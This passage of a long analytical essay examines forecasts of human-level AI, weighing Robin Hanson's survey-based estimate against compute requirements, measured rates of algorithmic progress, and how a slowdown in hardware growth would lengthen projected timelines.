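The argument is weaker against the 142-year estimate. Its 10^43 FLOP is only a hundred times Cotra's figure and less than the upper bound from sunlight. Xu calls it "more arguable but still extremely high", because it gives human designers hardly any advantage over natural selection.

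Xu objects to the 2016 survey's overall median of 36 years for a different reason. Many respondents had recently seen compute for the largest models grow tenfold a year. Thirty more years of that would take training runs from 10^23 to 10^53 FLOP, which nobody could afford. Slower growth in spending would tend to make a straight-line estimate too optimistic, but Xu also expects experts' scores to accelerate, which would make it too pessimistic. The argument doesn't establish which effect is larger.

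### Scores that rise late

If human-level AI needs far less than 10^76 FLOP, an expert's answer of 5% can't mean that nineteen more steps of the same size remain. Xu argues that experts' scores rise slowly at first and quickly near the end, so the last few orders of magnitude of inputs produce most of the apparent progress.

For example, if a laboratory built an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities, experts would probably say it was much less than 90% of the way to human level. Yet chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time that evolution took to produce people, and after more than 90% of the growth in brain size.

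The figure for brain size is true only on a logarithmic scale. A chimpanzee's brain weighs roughly a third as much as a person's. But going from a nematode worm's 302 neurons to a person's 86 billion takes about 8.5 orders of magnitude. The final factor of three is only half an order of magnitude, so the chimpanzee is 94% of the way on that scale.

Hanson told AI Impacts that much of the gap between people and chimpanzees comes from accumulated culture. If so, the gap is poor evidence for what extra brain tissue can do. The gap still supports Xu's point about scoring, because a few modest changes to the brain made an enormous difference to what our ancestors could do.

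How much late-rising scores shorten the wait depends on how the score is related to compute. Take a field that is now 5% of the way to human ability and whose compute grows a thousandfold every twenty years:

| How the score rises | Compute still needed | Wait at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Each tenfold increase adds the same number of points | 57 orders of magnitude | 380 years |
| Each tenfold increase doubles the score | 4.3 orders of magnitude | 29 years |
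| The score is proportional to compute | 1.3 orders of magnitude | 9 years |

In all three cases the field covered 4 or 5% of the distance in the last twenty years, so its experts could truthfully give Hanson's most common answer. That answer is consistent with both a wait of nine years and a wait of 380.

Some measures of AI ability grow by multiplication. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* reports this approximate relationship between training compute and the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. But task length is not a percentage of human ability, and nobody has checked whether experts' scores follow a similar curve.

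### What if ideas are the bottleneck?

Xu's calculation gives the compute that would be available after 372 years, which need not be the amount human-level AI requires. If researchers lack the right ideas, more hardware won't supply them, and most of the 10^76 FLOP could be unnecessary once researchers have those ideas.

Quartz quotes Hanson himself as saying that AI "takes software, not just hardware", and adds that computers have had the power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that researchers still couldn't solve all the small, messy problems that insects solve, even with hardware comparable to an insect's brain. He expected AI researchers to reply that they could reproduce an insect's core functions, but he thought its intelligence lay largely in doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings.

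The comparison with evolution partly answers this, since natural selection produced intelligence without any ideas. With enough compute, researchers could in principle find by trial and error what they couldn't design. But the creatures would need a simulated world to evolve in, and the estimates Ahuja and Schmidt collected of the extra compute this would take range from negligible to 10^60 FLOP.

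The necessary hardware may never exist either. Forethought's estimates leave room for about 11.5 more orders of magnitude in computing power on Earth. Adding all of that to the runs that Epoch AI considers possible by 2030 would give a total of around 10^40 to 10^42 FLOP, barely enough to match Cotra's figure. Reaching human-level AI before then would require a better method than evolution.

The history of neural networks suggests that ideas have often been ahead of the hardware. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* notes that Shannon had already established entropy as a way to measure how well a model predicts, and today's measures build on it. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, the basic unit of modern neural networks, in 1957, and was discussing "deep" networks by 1962. But some essential algorithms were still missing, including backpropagation,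 the method for training deep networks. Whether better hardware helped researchers find such methods is a separate question.

A forecaster who thinks ideas are the bottleneck still has to explain why new ideas should keep coming at the same pace. If the number of AI researchers had been growing by 4% a year, 372 more years of that growth would turn 10,000 researchers into about 22 billion. If their number stops growing, progress may slow and the wait may be longer than the formula gives.

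Evolution gives us a rough upper limit on the compute needed for human-level AI, but we have no similar limit on the number of ideas needed. The wait could therefore be very long, or short if only one or two ideas are missing. We can't tell which from Hanson's survey, because an expert who has seen 5% of the progress needed doesn't know how many discoveries the other 95% will take.

### Do experts already use a logarithmic scale?

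The savings example is a good criticism of experts only if they measure progress in absolute amounts, as the saver does when she counts dollars. If they already measure it by how many times the amount has multiplied by a fixed factor, it is right to extend their answers in a straight line.

Their reports about pace suggest that many of them do something closer to this. If compute grows a thousandfold in twenty years and the score is proportional to it, about 97% of the gain comes in the last ten years. That acceleration would be obvious to anyone in the field, yet by AI Impacts' count, most people in Hanson's survey with a recorded view saw none. The 67% who in 2016 reported faster progress fit the middle row of the table better, since a score that doubles with each tenfold increase in compute gains about three times as much in the second decade as in the first.

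Hanson has also explained how exponential growth in computing could produce steady results. In *Lognormal Jobs*, a post on his blog, he imagines that computers can replace people in a job once they reach a certain level of power, which varies enormously between jobs. The levels form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Exponential growth moves computers along this scale at a constant speed, so they displace workers at a fairly steady rate. A book review in Reason reports that computer prices fell for 70 years while the rate of job displacement stayed about the same.

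But few jobs lie at the edges of a bell curve. When computers can do 5% of jobs, they are still in the lower tail, and that share will be growing almost four times as fast by the time it reaches half. Extending the pace at 5% in a straight line would therefore overestimate the wait for 95% by a factor of more than two and a half, even though progress would slow again over the last few percent. Replying to Hanson, a writer at Econlib (2011) made the similar point that S-curves can look straight for a long time near the bottom.

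Hanson allows that jobs may clump together on the scale, which would cause bursts and lulls. A large clump near the power of a human brain is plausible, because seeing and moving take up much of the brain and many jobs depend on both.

A logarithmic scale also doesn't justify the estimate of 372 years if the experts are counting compute. If three orders of magnitude are 5% of the distance to human level, the full distance is sixty, which is again the requirement that Xu called absurd. Suppose instead that an expert thinks 10^41 FLOP would be enough, when the largest run uses 10^23 and the last twenty years have added three orders of magnitude. The field has then covered 3 of the 21 orders of magnitude between its starting point and human level, so she should answer 14%, which implies a wait of 120 years. An answer of 5% is defensible only if the experts are counting multiplications of something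 with no fixed relationship to compute, such as halvings of an error rate.

### Doublings of the economy

Hanson seems to have meant his estimate as a number of economic doublings rather than calendar years. When he calculates how long the em era would last, he treats three centuries as about twenty doublings of the world economy and measures AI progress by those doublings, however quickly they come. He reasons that economies grow mainly through innovation, so output doubles when abilities double on average across all sectors. As long as AI keeps pace with the other sectors, each doubling brings it a certain distance closer to human level.

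Xu reads this as a sign that Hanson accepts the enormous input requirements. That seems only partly right. Twenty doublings make the economy about a million times larger, a huge increase but far less than 10^53. That absurd total comes from hardware, which improved much faster than the economy, and Hanson doesn't say how much hardware AI needs.

Even so, he can't ignore hardware altogether. At past rates, the price of computing fell almost a hundredfold during each of his fifteen-year doublings. If that fall caused much of the progress his experts observed, a future doubling without it would advance AI less.

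At Open Philanthropy's slower growth rate, three centuries contain 10 to 15 doublings instead of 20. The wait in years stays the same if the growth rate does, but an em economy that doubled every month would get through the remaining doublings sooner.

The date in an input-based forecast depends on how fast the inputs grow, and AI's inputs don't have to grow at the same rate as the economy. The training runs that Epoch AI considers possible by 2030 are 5 to 7 orders of magnitude larger than GPT-3's. At the pace in Xu's calculation, growth of that size would take 37 to 50 years instead of ten. Growth could also slow down. *Slowdown After 2028* considers a future in which repeating about six years of recent growth in training compute takes 20 to 25 years.

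Hanson may well be right that equal steps toward human ability require equal multiplications of the inputs. In that case, progress could take centuries, or stall, if the inputs stop multiplying. His estimate of how many steps remain is much harder to defend. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is 18 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training run, and the old trends in hardware and economic growth would cover that distance in 124 years. Adding six orders of magnitude for luck extends this to 166 years. A forecaster who has no idea how many of the 18 are necessary, and gives each the same chance of being the last one needed, would expect even odds of reaching human level after nine, or 62 years.

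Hanson's estimate of "at least a century" is therefore defensible for someone who thinks AI needs nearly as much compute as evolution did and its inputs will grow no faster than they did before 2012. A wait of two to four centuries requires either a severe slowdown in those inputs or a shortage of ideas that more compute can't make up for.

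## How far does software progress depend on hardware?

If laboratories' computing power stopped growing, AI could still improve through better methods, unless finding or using those methods also takes more computing power. To judge this, we need to know how fast methods improve and why.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents early evidence on the speed of software progress. Where she could, Grace compared programs on similar machines. Elsewhere she subtracted a rough estimate of what faster machines had contributed from the total improvement.

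| Task | Progress | Contribution of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability (finding true/false values that meet a set of logical conditions) | 5–15% a year in competitions | Nearly all |
| Chess | 50 rating points a year for four decades | About half |
| Go | One handicap stone a year for three decades | About half |
| Physics simulations | Varied | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year for two decades | Unclear |
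| Mixed integer programming (planning problems with whole-number quantities) | Speed doubled every year | All |
| Machine learning | Accuracy rose ever more slowly, except in some vision tasks | Not separated |

Overall, gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. The two can be told apart in chess. Software improvements account for the roughly 200 points by which a later version of the best program of 2006 outrated the original on equivalent hardware. When a Swedish rating list moved its programs to machines with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a newer operating system, their ratings rose by 120 points.

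These figures probably overstate typical progress, because people tend to report on algorithms that have improved a lot. For the satisfiability competitions, whose organizers didn't choose problems to show off progress, Grace's summary gives progress of 5–15% a year, although her detailed tables show solving times falling by 12–29%. A researcher who wanted to illustrate fast progress picked a problem that took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and a hundredth of a second in 2001, on unknown hardware. People also noticed the physics simulations and planning problems in the table after they had improved.

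### Why would software keep pace with hardware?

Hanson found it surprising that hardware and algorithms improve at similar rates, because huge companies make chips through tightly coordinated research, while many small groups of programmers improve algorithms by watching and copying each other. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a 2013 blog post that quotes a draft of Grace's report, he suggests that good ideas for algorithms are always plentiful but most are hard to explore on limited hardware, so cheaper computers let researchers try more ideas and find some that work.

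He later added a second explanation, which is that people may already know better algorithms that don't help on small machines. Suppose one method takes *n*² steps to process *n* items and another takes 1,000 × *n*. The first is ten times faster for 100 items, but the second is a thousand times faster for a million. A programmer who switches methods when machines are big enough will report a large algorithmic gain, even though the second method was already known.

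In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson gives fifteen reasons for doubting that a small team's AI could rapidly improve itself and overtake the world. One is that algorithm progress "seems driven by hardware progress", for which he cites only Grace's report. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*.

McCluskey objected that Grace had measured hardware and software progress without testing whether one caused the other. A common cause could also produce similar rates, as when growing demand for computing pays for both more chip engineers and more programmers. This matters for forecasts because a physical limit on chips will slow software if hardware drives it, but if demand drives both, software can keep improving as before. McCluskey gave Hanson's claim less than a 50% chance of being right. He later suspected that the similar rates were mostly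 a selection effect, since people rarely study algorithms that have stopped improving.

Hanson proposed a test of whether hardware drives software progress. Processors had nearly stopped getting faster at running operations one after another, but were still getting better at running many in parallel. If hardware drives software, progress should slow for algorithms that depend on serial speed and continue for those that can run in parallel. More than four years later, McCluskey thought events had been consistent with this prediction, but that it hadn't been surprising. Programmers would also have shifted their efforts to parallel algorithms if they had simply followed the market.

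### How fast does AI software improve?

AI researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes to train a system to the same level of performance. The standard example comes from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 popular open-source models and found that by 2019 it took 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, the neural network that won the main image-recognition contest in 2012. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 16 months, or rose 1.7-fold a year.

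How much better algorithms seem to matter depends on the level of performance that researchers choose to match. Early methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so algorithms seem to matter little. But they might need enormously more compute to reach a hard target, in which case algorithms seem to account for nearly all the progress.

The 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from an equation that predicts a language model's errors from its size and the amount of text it was trained on. It treats better software as equivalent to a larger model and more text, and fits a yearly growth rate for each. By its estimate, the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023.

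More recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of many tests on a single scale of ability, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists that paper's main estimate as sixfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 across families of models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold or 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, depending on how its author combines the results for different levels of ability. Over five years, threefold annual progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 243, sixfold by nearly 8,000 and 16-fold by about a million.

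The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold estimate covers only pre-training, when a language model learns to predict text. The higher estimates also include some of the gains from post-training, such as teaching a model to reason through a problem before answering. Reasoning makes a model use more compute for each answer, which a count of training compute doesn't include.

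MIRI's figure also measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly later developers can match an ability that someone has already reached. They can do this through distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. But somebody had to train the larger model first, so catch-up progress is weak evidence of how much compute a laboratory would need to reach a new level of ability.

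The data are also thin. In the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimates of yearly progress at individual levels of ability range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. A commenter objected that two models known for using a lot of compute had skewed the results, but withdrew the objection when removing them lowered the higher of the paper's two overall estimates to 44-fold and left the lower at 16-fold. He still expected the compute needed to match one recent model to fall about 13-fold in a year, although he thought newer models were also more likely to have been trained specifically for the tests.

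The threefold estimate also depends on the statistical assumption that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the true rate could be up to nine times slower or substantially faster. The Epoch AI writer's own best guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. The evidence does not support an estimate much more precise than "several times a year".

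### Do the gains depend on scale?

Even threefold progress is much faster than the fall in computing prices. At the rate in the 2016 questionnaire, a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing each year. But laboratories also spent more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute behind notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, threefold software progress is a little over three-quarters of that growth, which is within the range Grace found in 2013. Hanson's coincidence therefore holds for AI when we compare software progress with growth in the compute laboratories used, rather than with the fall in prices.

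To find the innovations behind this progress, Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All the improvements they tested, together with the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer that language models use today, made training only 7.9 times more efficient. The earlier estimate of progress from 2012 to 2023 was 22,000-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 instead of 7.9, so the improvements partly overlap.

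Much of the missing progress appeared in comparisons of models of different sizes. At a low level of performance, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. At a higher level it needed 29 times less, and extrapolating to the scale of 2017's training runs gives about 77 times less. So after researchers invented the transformer that year, its measured advantage could keep growing without further inventions, as long as laboratories kept buying compute.

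Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain when they extrapolate to 2023 levels of compute. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and from "Chinchilla" scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Neither change helps small training runs much.

The measured rate of progress depends on the starting point for the comparison. If a series of ever larger transformers all use the same design, their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year. Their advantage over a simpler transformer stays at a factor of two, so annual progress by that measure is zero. A comparison with LSTMs could therefore show rapid algorithmic progress even if nobody had improved on the current design.

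The evidence for this is suggestive, but it rests on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude, from LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17 FLOP to the 2023 scale of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Small errors in the slopes would change the totals substantially, though the two big changes still account for most of the gain when the difference in slope is 25% larger or smaller. Researchers have also spent far less effort on scaling up LSTMs, so a well-tuned one might do better.

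Epoch AI argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress may instead come from better data, including filtered, purpose-made or synthetic text, and that models' abilities kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues didn't run experiments on data, but they cite a comparison in which most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency. That comparison doesn't cover distillation or most of the newest data. If better data did produce much of the progress, software may depend less on scale than their results suggest, except where the data come from a larger model.

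The findings on scale support Hanson's second explanation more directly than his first, since they concern known methods that are more useful on bigger machines. But they also make his first explanation more plausible. A method that only helps large models looks unimpressive in a small test, so researchers without enough compute may discard it. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

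### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

A laboratory short of compute could hire more people to choose its experiments more carefully. How far this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, an economic measure of how easily one input can replace another. Compute and research labor are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either limits what the other can achieve.

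The table shows what happens to research output if compute stays fixed while the workforce grows, assuming the standard formula with equal weights on the two inputs.

| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the output | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could only double the output.

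*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and the laboratories shifted heavily toward it, so the two are probably substitutes. The estimated elasticity was 2.58.

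But researchers may need a certain number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, not just a certain amount of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models need a thousand times more of it, each experiment costs a hundred times as much. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

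Neither result is strong. There are only 27 observations, one for each laboratory in each year, and the staff counts include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact share hardly matters if it was constant, but if it varied, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because the assumption fixes the number of large experiments a laboratory can run.

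### The case for progress on fixed hardware

AI systems that can do AI research would increase the supply of research labor far more than hiring could. Each software improvement would let the same chips run more or better automated researchers, which could then improve the software again. If doubling total research effort more than doubles efficiency, each round of improvement can be larger than the last, and progress accelerates without new hardware. If it less than doubles efficiency, the process gradually dies out. Epoch AI reports that existing estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. The estimates assume that software efficiency triples each year, so they would be higher if progress were faster. But they could be too high, because some of the gains they credit to research effort may have come from larger training runs.

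*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds a "coherent pathway" to such an explosion. It judges that gains from automating research haven't reached the necessary threshold but are probably approaching it. Its evidence on compute is mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they have to.

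Much therefore depends on how well automated researchers can learn from small experiments. If they could reliably predict how a method will perform at a thousand times the scale, they could run a thousand small tests with the compute needed for one large one. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their model, but it affects whether an explosion occurs only if it keeps improving. Gundlach's experiments are somewhat encouraging, because the difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers was already visible in small models. But extrapolating that difference over five orders of magnitude is uncertain, and automated researchers would face the same problem.

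Experiments are also only one use of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separately considers shortages of compute for experiments, for running automated researchers and for training new models, as well as shortages of human labor for tasks that AI can't yet do. Any of these shortages could weaken the feedback. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models software-driven acceleration but explicitly leaves out limits on training and experimental compute, so it can't show whether those limits would stop the acceleration. The Epoch AI writer leans against an explosion but gives roughly a 15% chance that software could improve by five orders of magnitude in a year.

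### If compute grows more slowly

If software progress doesn't depend on hardware, methods will keep improving at the same pace even if compute grows at half its previous rate. For this to happen, either researchers must be able to find and test good ideas without ever larger experiments, or automated researchers must be able to compensate for the experiments they can't run.

If software progress depends wholly on hardware progress, halving the rate of hardware improvement will also halve the rate of software improvement. Hanson similarly predicted in 2013 that a substantial slowdown in parallel hardware would slow algorithmic progress by a comparable amount.

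If software progress depends partly on hardware, it will slow by less than half. This seems the most likely of the three possibilities, because some improvements help at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the methods behind the 3,360-fold gain at 2023's scale would still give perhaps a 20-fold gain in a run of only 10^16 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, that is a little over a third of the progress. The share of progress that would continue in a real slowdown could be smaller if researchers needed large machines to discover those methods, or larger if better data can contribute more of the progress.

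## How would a hardware slowdown change the timeline?

If compute grew at half its old rate, the wait for human-level AI could stay much the same or double, depending on how much of the progress comes from hardware. The answer also depends on which old rate we mean, because compute has recently grown much faster than in the years Hanson's experts were judging.

### What can slow, and where it stands in late 2026

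A laboratory's compute depends on how much computing a dollar buys, the supply of chips and electricity, and how much the laboratory spends. Growth in any of these can slow without the others slowing. If engineers run out of ways to make chips cheaper, a laboratory can still double its compute by doubling its budget. If factories can't make enough chips, bigger budgets mostly push up prices. And if investors lose patience, laboratories may stop buying chips even while chips get cheaper.

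The latest price-performance figures, from 2025, show little sign of a slowdown. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) projects that if present trends continue, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10^20 FLOP in twenty years. It also reports that all of Nvidia's data-center chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21 operations a second at the end of 2024, and that buyers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia chips that year. Dividing a year of operations at that rate by the year's spending gives roughly 10^18 FLOP per dollar. The projected gain is about 240-fold in twenty years, or 1.3-fold a year, close to the 1.35-fold in the 2016 questionnaire. The starting figure is crude, but a twofold error in it would change the annual rate by only about 0.05.

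Computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI. Capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, rose 4.6-fold, so counting operations alone understates the improvement. But buyers still want more chips than manufacturers can deliver, according to a May 2026 overview listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The shortage is worse where governments restrict sales. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of that country's compute. Electricity may become the tighter limit later, though Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 still allows training runs at least 100,000 times larger than GPT-3's.

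Spending is growing fastest. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or almost $40 billion at an annual rate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Much of this spending depends on investors. Erdil noted in 2025 that OpenAI did not expect its income to cover its costs until 2029.

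Growth in computing at the leading laboratories has to slow toward the growth of the total supply within a few years, even if chipmakers keep up their present pace. If a laboratory quadruples its spending each year and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, its compute grows about fivefold annually. The world's AI compute grows only 2.6-fold, so the laboratory's share doubles every year. Starting from 5%, it would have 40% after three years and need more than the entire supply after five.

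That pace is high by historical standards. On Xu's assumption, compute for AI research grew a thousandfold in the twenty years before Hanson's survey, or about 1.4-fold a year. Halving today's growth rate on a logarithmic scale would lower it from 2.6-fold to 1.6-fold a year, which is still faster. The rate would have to fall by almost two-thirds on that scale to match the pace behind the estimate of two to four centuries. A slowdown from the present rate could therefore easily delay a forecast made in 2026 without delaying one made in 2012.

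### Hanson's factor of two

Hanson expected computer hardware to improve more slowly in the coming decades than in past ones, relative to other areas of innovation. He also expected innovation to matter less for economic growth, and estimated that the two changes together would roughly halve the pace of AI progress.

Hanson was counting doublings of an economy run by brain emulations (ems), so this is not a reason to double the wait for human-level AI. Each doubling of today's economy counts as one step of progress in AI, but an em economy can also grow by making more ems, which requires no new ideas. If half of its growth comes from making more ems, the economy doubles twice for every step. Ten steps toward human-level AI then take twenty doublings, or twenty months instead of ten if the economy doubles monthly.

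Hanson called this effect more important than slower hardware. Programmers could inspect brain circuits and experiment on them, so he also expected ems to help AI research, but by less than a factor of two. The two adjustments roughly cancel, so he still expected the em era to last through many doublings.

The estimate is weak because Hanson never says how much hardware will slow or how much of AI progress depends on it. His example of ems making more ems already gives the full factor of two, which leaves nothing for hardware to add. The larger part of the argument also doesn't apply before ems exist. Hanson gives a reason to expect some delay from slower hardware, but his factor of two doesn't justify doubling 380 years to 760.

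### A formula for the delay

No published forecast supplies the following formula, which just extends the surveys' assumption of a constant pace. Let *T* be the remaining wait at the old pace and *s* the share of progress that comes from hardware growth. Suppose that hardware growth falls to a fraction *r* of its old rate, while all other progress continues as before. The new pace, as a fraction of the old one, is

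(1 − *s*) + *s* × *r* = 1 − *s*(1 − *r*)

and the new wait is

*T* / (1 − *s*(1 − *r*))

If hardware contributes half of all progress and its growth halves, the field moves at three-quarters of its old pace, so each estimated time to human level becomes a third longer. The table applies the formula to the 2016 survey's median of 36 years and to the 380 years implied by the most common answer Hanson received.

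| Share of progress from hardware (*s*) | Hardware growth that remains (*r*) | 36 years becomes | 380 years becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Half | 41 years | 434 years |
| 50% | Half | 48 years | 507 years |
| 82% | Half | 61 years | 644 years |
| 100% | Half | 72 years | 760 years |
| 50% | None | 72 years | 760 years |
| 100% | None | Never | Never |

The share *s* should include any software progress that depends on hardware. For example, suppose hardware directly supplies half of all progress and software the other half, but a little under two-thirds of the software gains appear only on bigger machines, as Gundlach's experiments suggest. Hardware growth is then responsible for about 82% of all progress: 50% directly and about 32% through software.

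GPT-3's training compute is 18 orders of magnitude below Cotra's estimate of the compute used by evolution. Closing that gap would take 124 years at the old trends, with cheaper hardware supplying about 90% of the growth and a larger economy the rest. If price-performance improved half as fast and spending grew as before, it would take 225 years. A hardware slowdown therefore matters much more to a forecaster who expects AI to need that much compute than to one who thinks it needs a few new ideas.

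The formula also assumes that the slowdown starts now. If it starts in ten years, only the part of the wait after that gets longer. With *s* and *r* both at one half, a 36-year estimate becomes 45 years instead of 48, and a 380-year estimate becomes 503 instead of 507. The start date therefore matters much more for short forecasts, and a slowdown that begins in six years would have little effect on a forecast of human-level AI within five.

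With these numbers, Hanson's factor of two is possible. If a third of the em economy's growth came from making more ems, the economy would double 1.5 times for each step of innovation. Hardware with *s* and *r* at one half would lengthen the timeline by another third, giving a combined factor of 1.5 × 1.33 = 2. But other values would also give two, and Hanson doesn't say which he had in mind.

### What researchers say about halved inputs

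In its surveys, AI Impacts asked researchers how much slower progress would have been with less of a given input. In 2016, each person who received this part answered three of five questions, chosen at random. Grace and colleagues' paper on that survey lists the topic without giving results, but AI Impacts published the medians separately.

| Imagined change over the past decade | Answers | Median loss of progress |
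|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 71 | 30% |
| Computing costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 64 | 50% |
| Half as much effort on training data | 71 | 40% |
| Half as much funding | 68 | 40% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 59 | 50% |

A 50% loss halves the field's pace, so the remaining wait doubles. If we take the median answer about computing costs at face value, 36 years becomes 72 and 380 becomes 760.

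However, the answers don't fit a model in which each input contributes a fixed share of progress. On a logarithmic scale, a fall by a factor of 5 is about 54% of a fall by a factor of 20, so hardware would have to account for 108% of all progress for that change to remove half of it. By the same reasoning, algorithms account for 100%, data and funding for 80% each, and researcher effort for 60%. These shares add up to more than four times the total.

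Part of the excess comes from overlap, since funding pays for both chips and researchers. The inputs may also multiply each other's effects. A better algorithm and the hardware to run it may each be of little use without the other. If progress is proportional to each of them, halving either one halves progress, and halving both leaves a quarter. Using the formula with a modest hardware share would then understate the delay from slower hardware, because that share doesn't reflect how much the other inputs depend on hardware.

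But these medians are too rough to support a precise theory. All five questions gave 20 as an example answer, the one on researchers also gave 50, and the one on hardware also gave 75. People who had just read the word "half" may have found 50% a natural reply. Each question also had only 59 to 71 answers, and these varied widely.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about the same five inputs. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. In 2016, algorithms had tied with computing costs for the largest effect. One plausible reason is that by 2023 respondents had seen laboratories get much better language models by training larger ones.

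The questions don't impose equal cuts, though. If computing costs had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, computing would have ended the decade four times as expensive as it really was, whereas the question about researchers halves their number throughout. Hardware may have ranked first partly because respondents imagined losing more of it.

Grace and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the 2023 answers. The estimated losses were fairly similar across the five inputs, which they see as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of AI progress. They also found more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question. Someone who thought progress would have been unaffected might have written 100, meaning that 100% of it would still have happened.

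Both surveys support the view that slower hardware would substantially delay human-level AI. They give much weaker support for any particular length of delay, and no respondent said how long a slowdown would last or whether laboratories could adapt to it.

### Time horizons when compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give a more detailed estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They forecast the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. A system's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. For software tasks, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

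The model has two equations. In the first, the horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of the algorithms *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

The second equation says how fast algorithms improve when laboratories spend an amount of compute *E* on experiments:

rate of improvement in *A* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ describes how much extra experiments help. If experimental compute (*E*) grows at a steady percentage rate, algorithms (*A*) eventually improve at a steady percentage rate equal to λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. If compute growth halves, growth in *A* therefore halves after a short adjustment.

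Whitfill and colleagues then observe that compute and the time horizon have both grown at constant rates. In their model, this is possible only if a given percentage increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by a fixed percentage. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. This corresponds to *s* = 1 in the simpler formula.

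To check this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same algorithms. They inferred most of the horizons from results on other tests. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. The slope was similar in both families, at about 0.45, so a model trained with ten times the compute could handle tasks nearly three times as long.

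The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. One reason is that the Llama models, which range from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, were all trained on the same text, and extra size helps less if the amount of text stays the same. Adjusting for this improved the fit but didn't remove the bend entirely. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the evidence as decisive because it covers only two model families.

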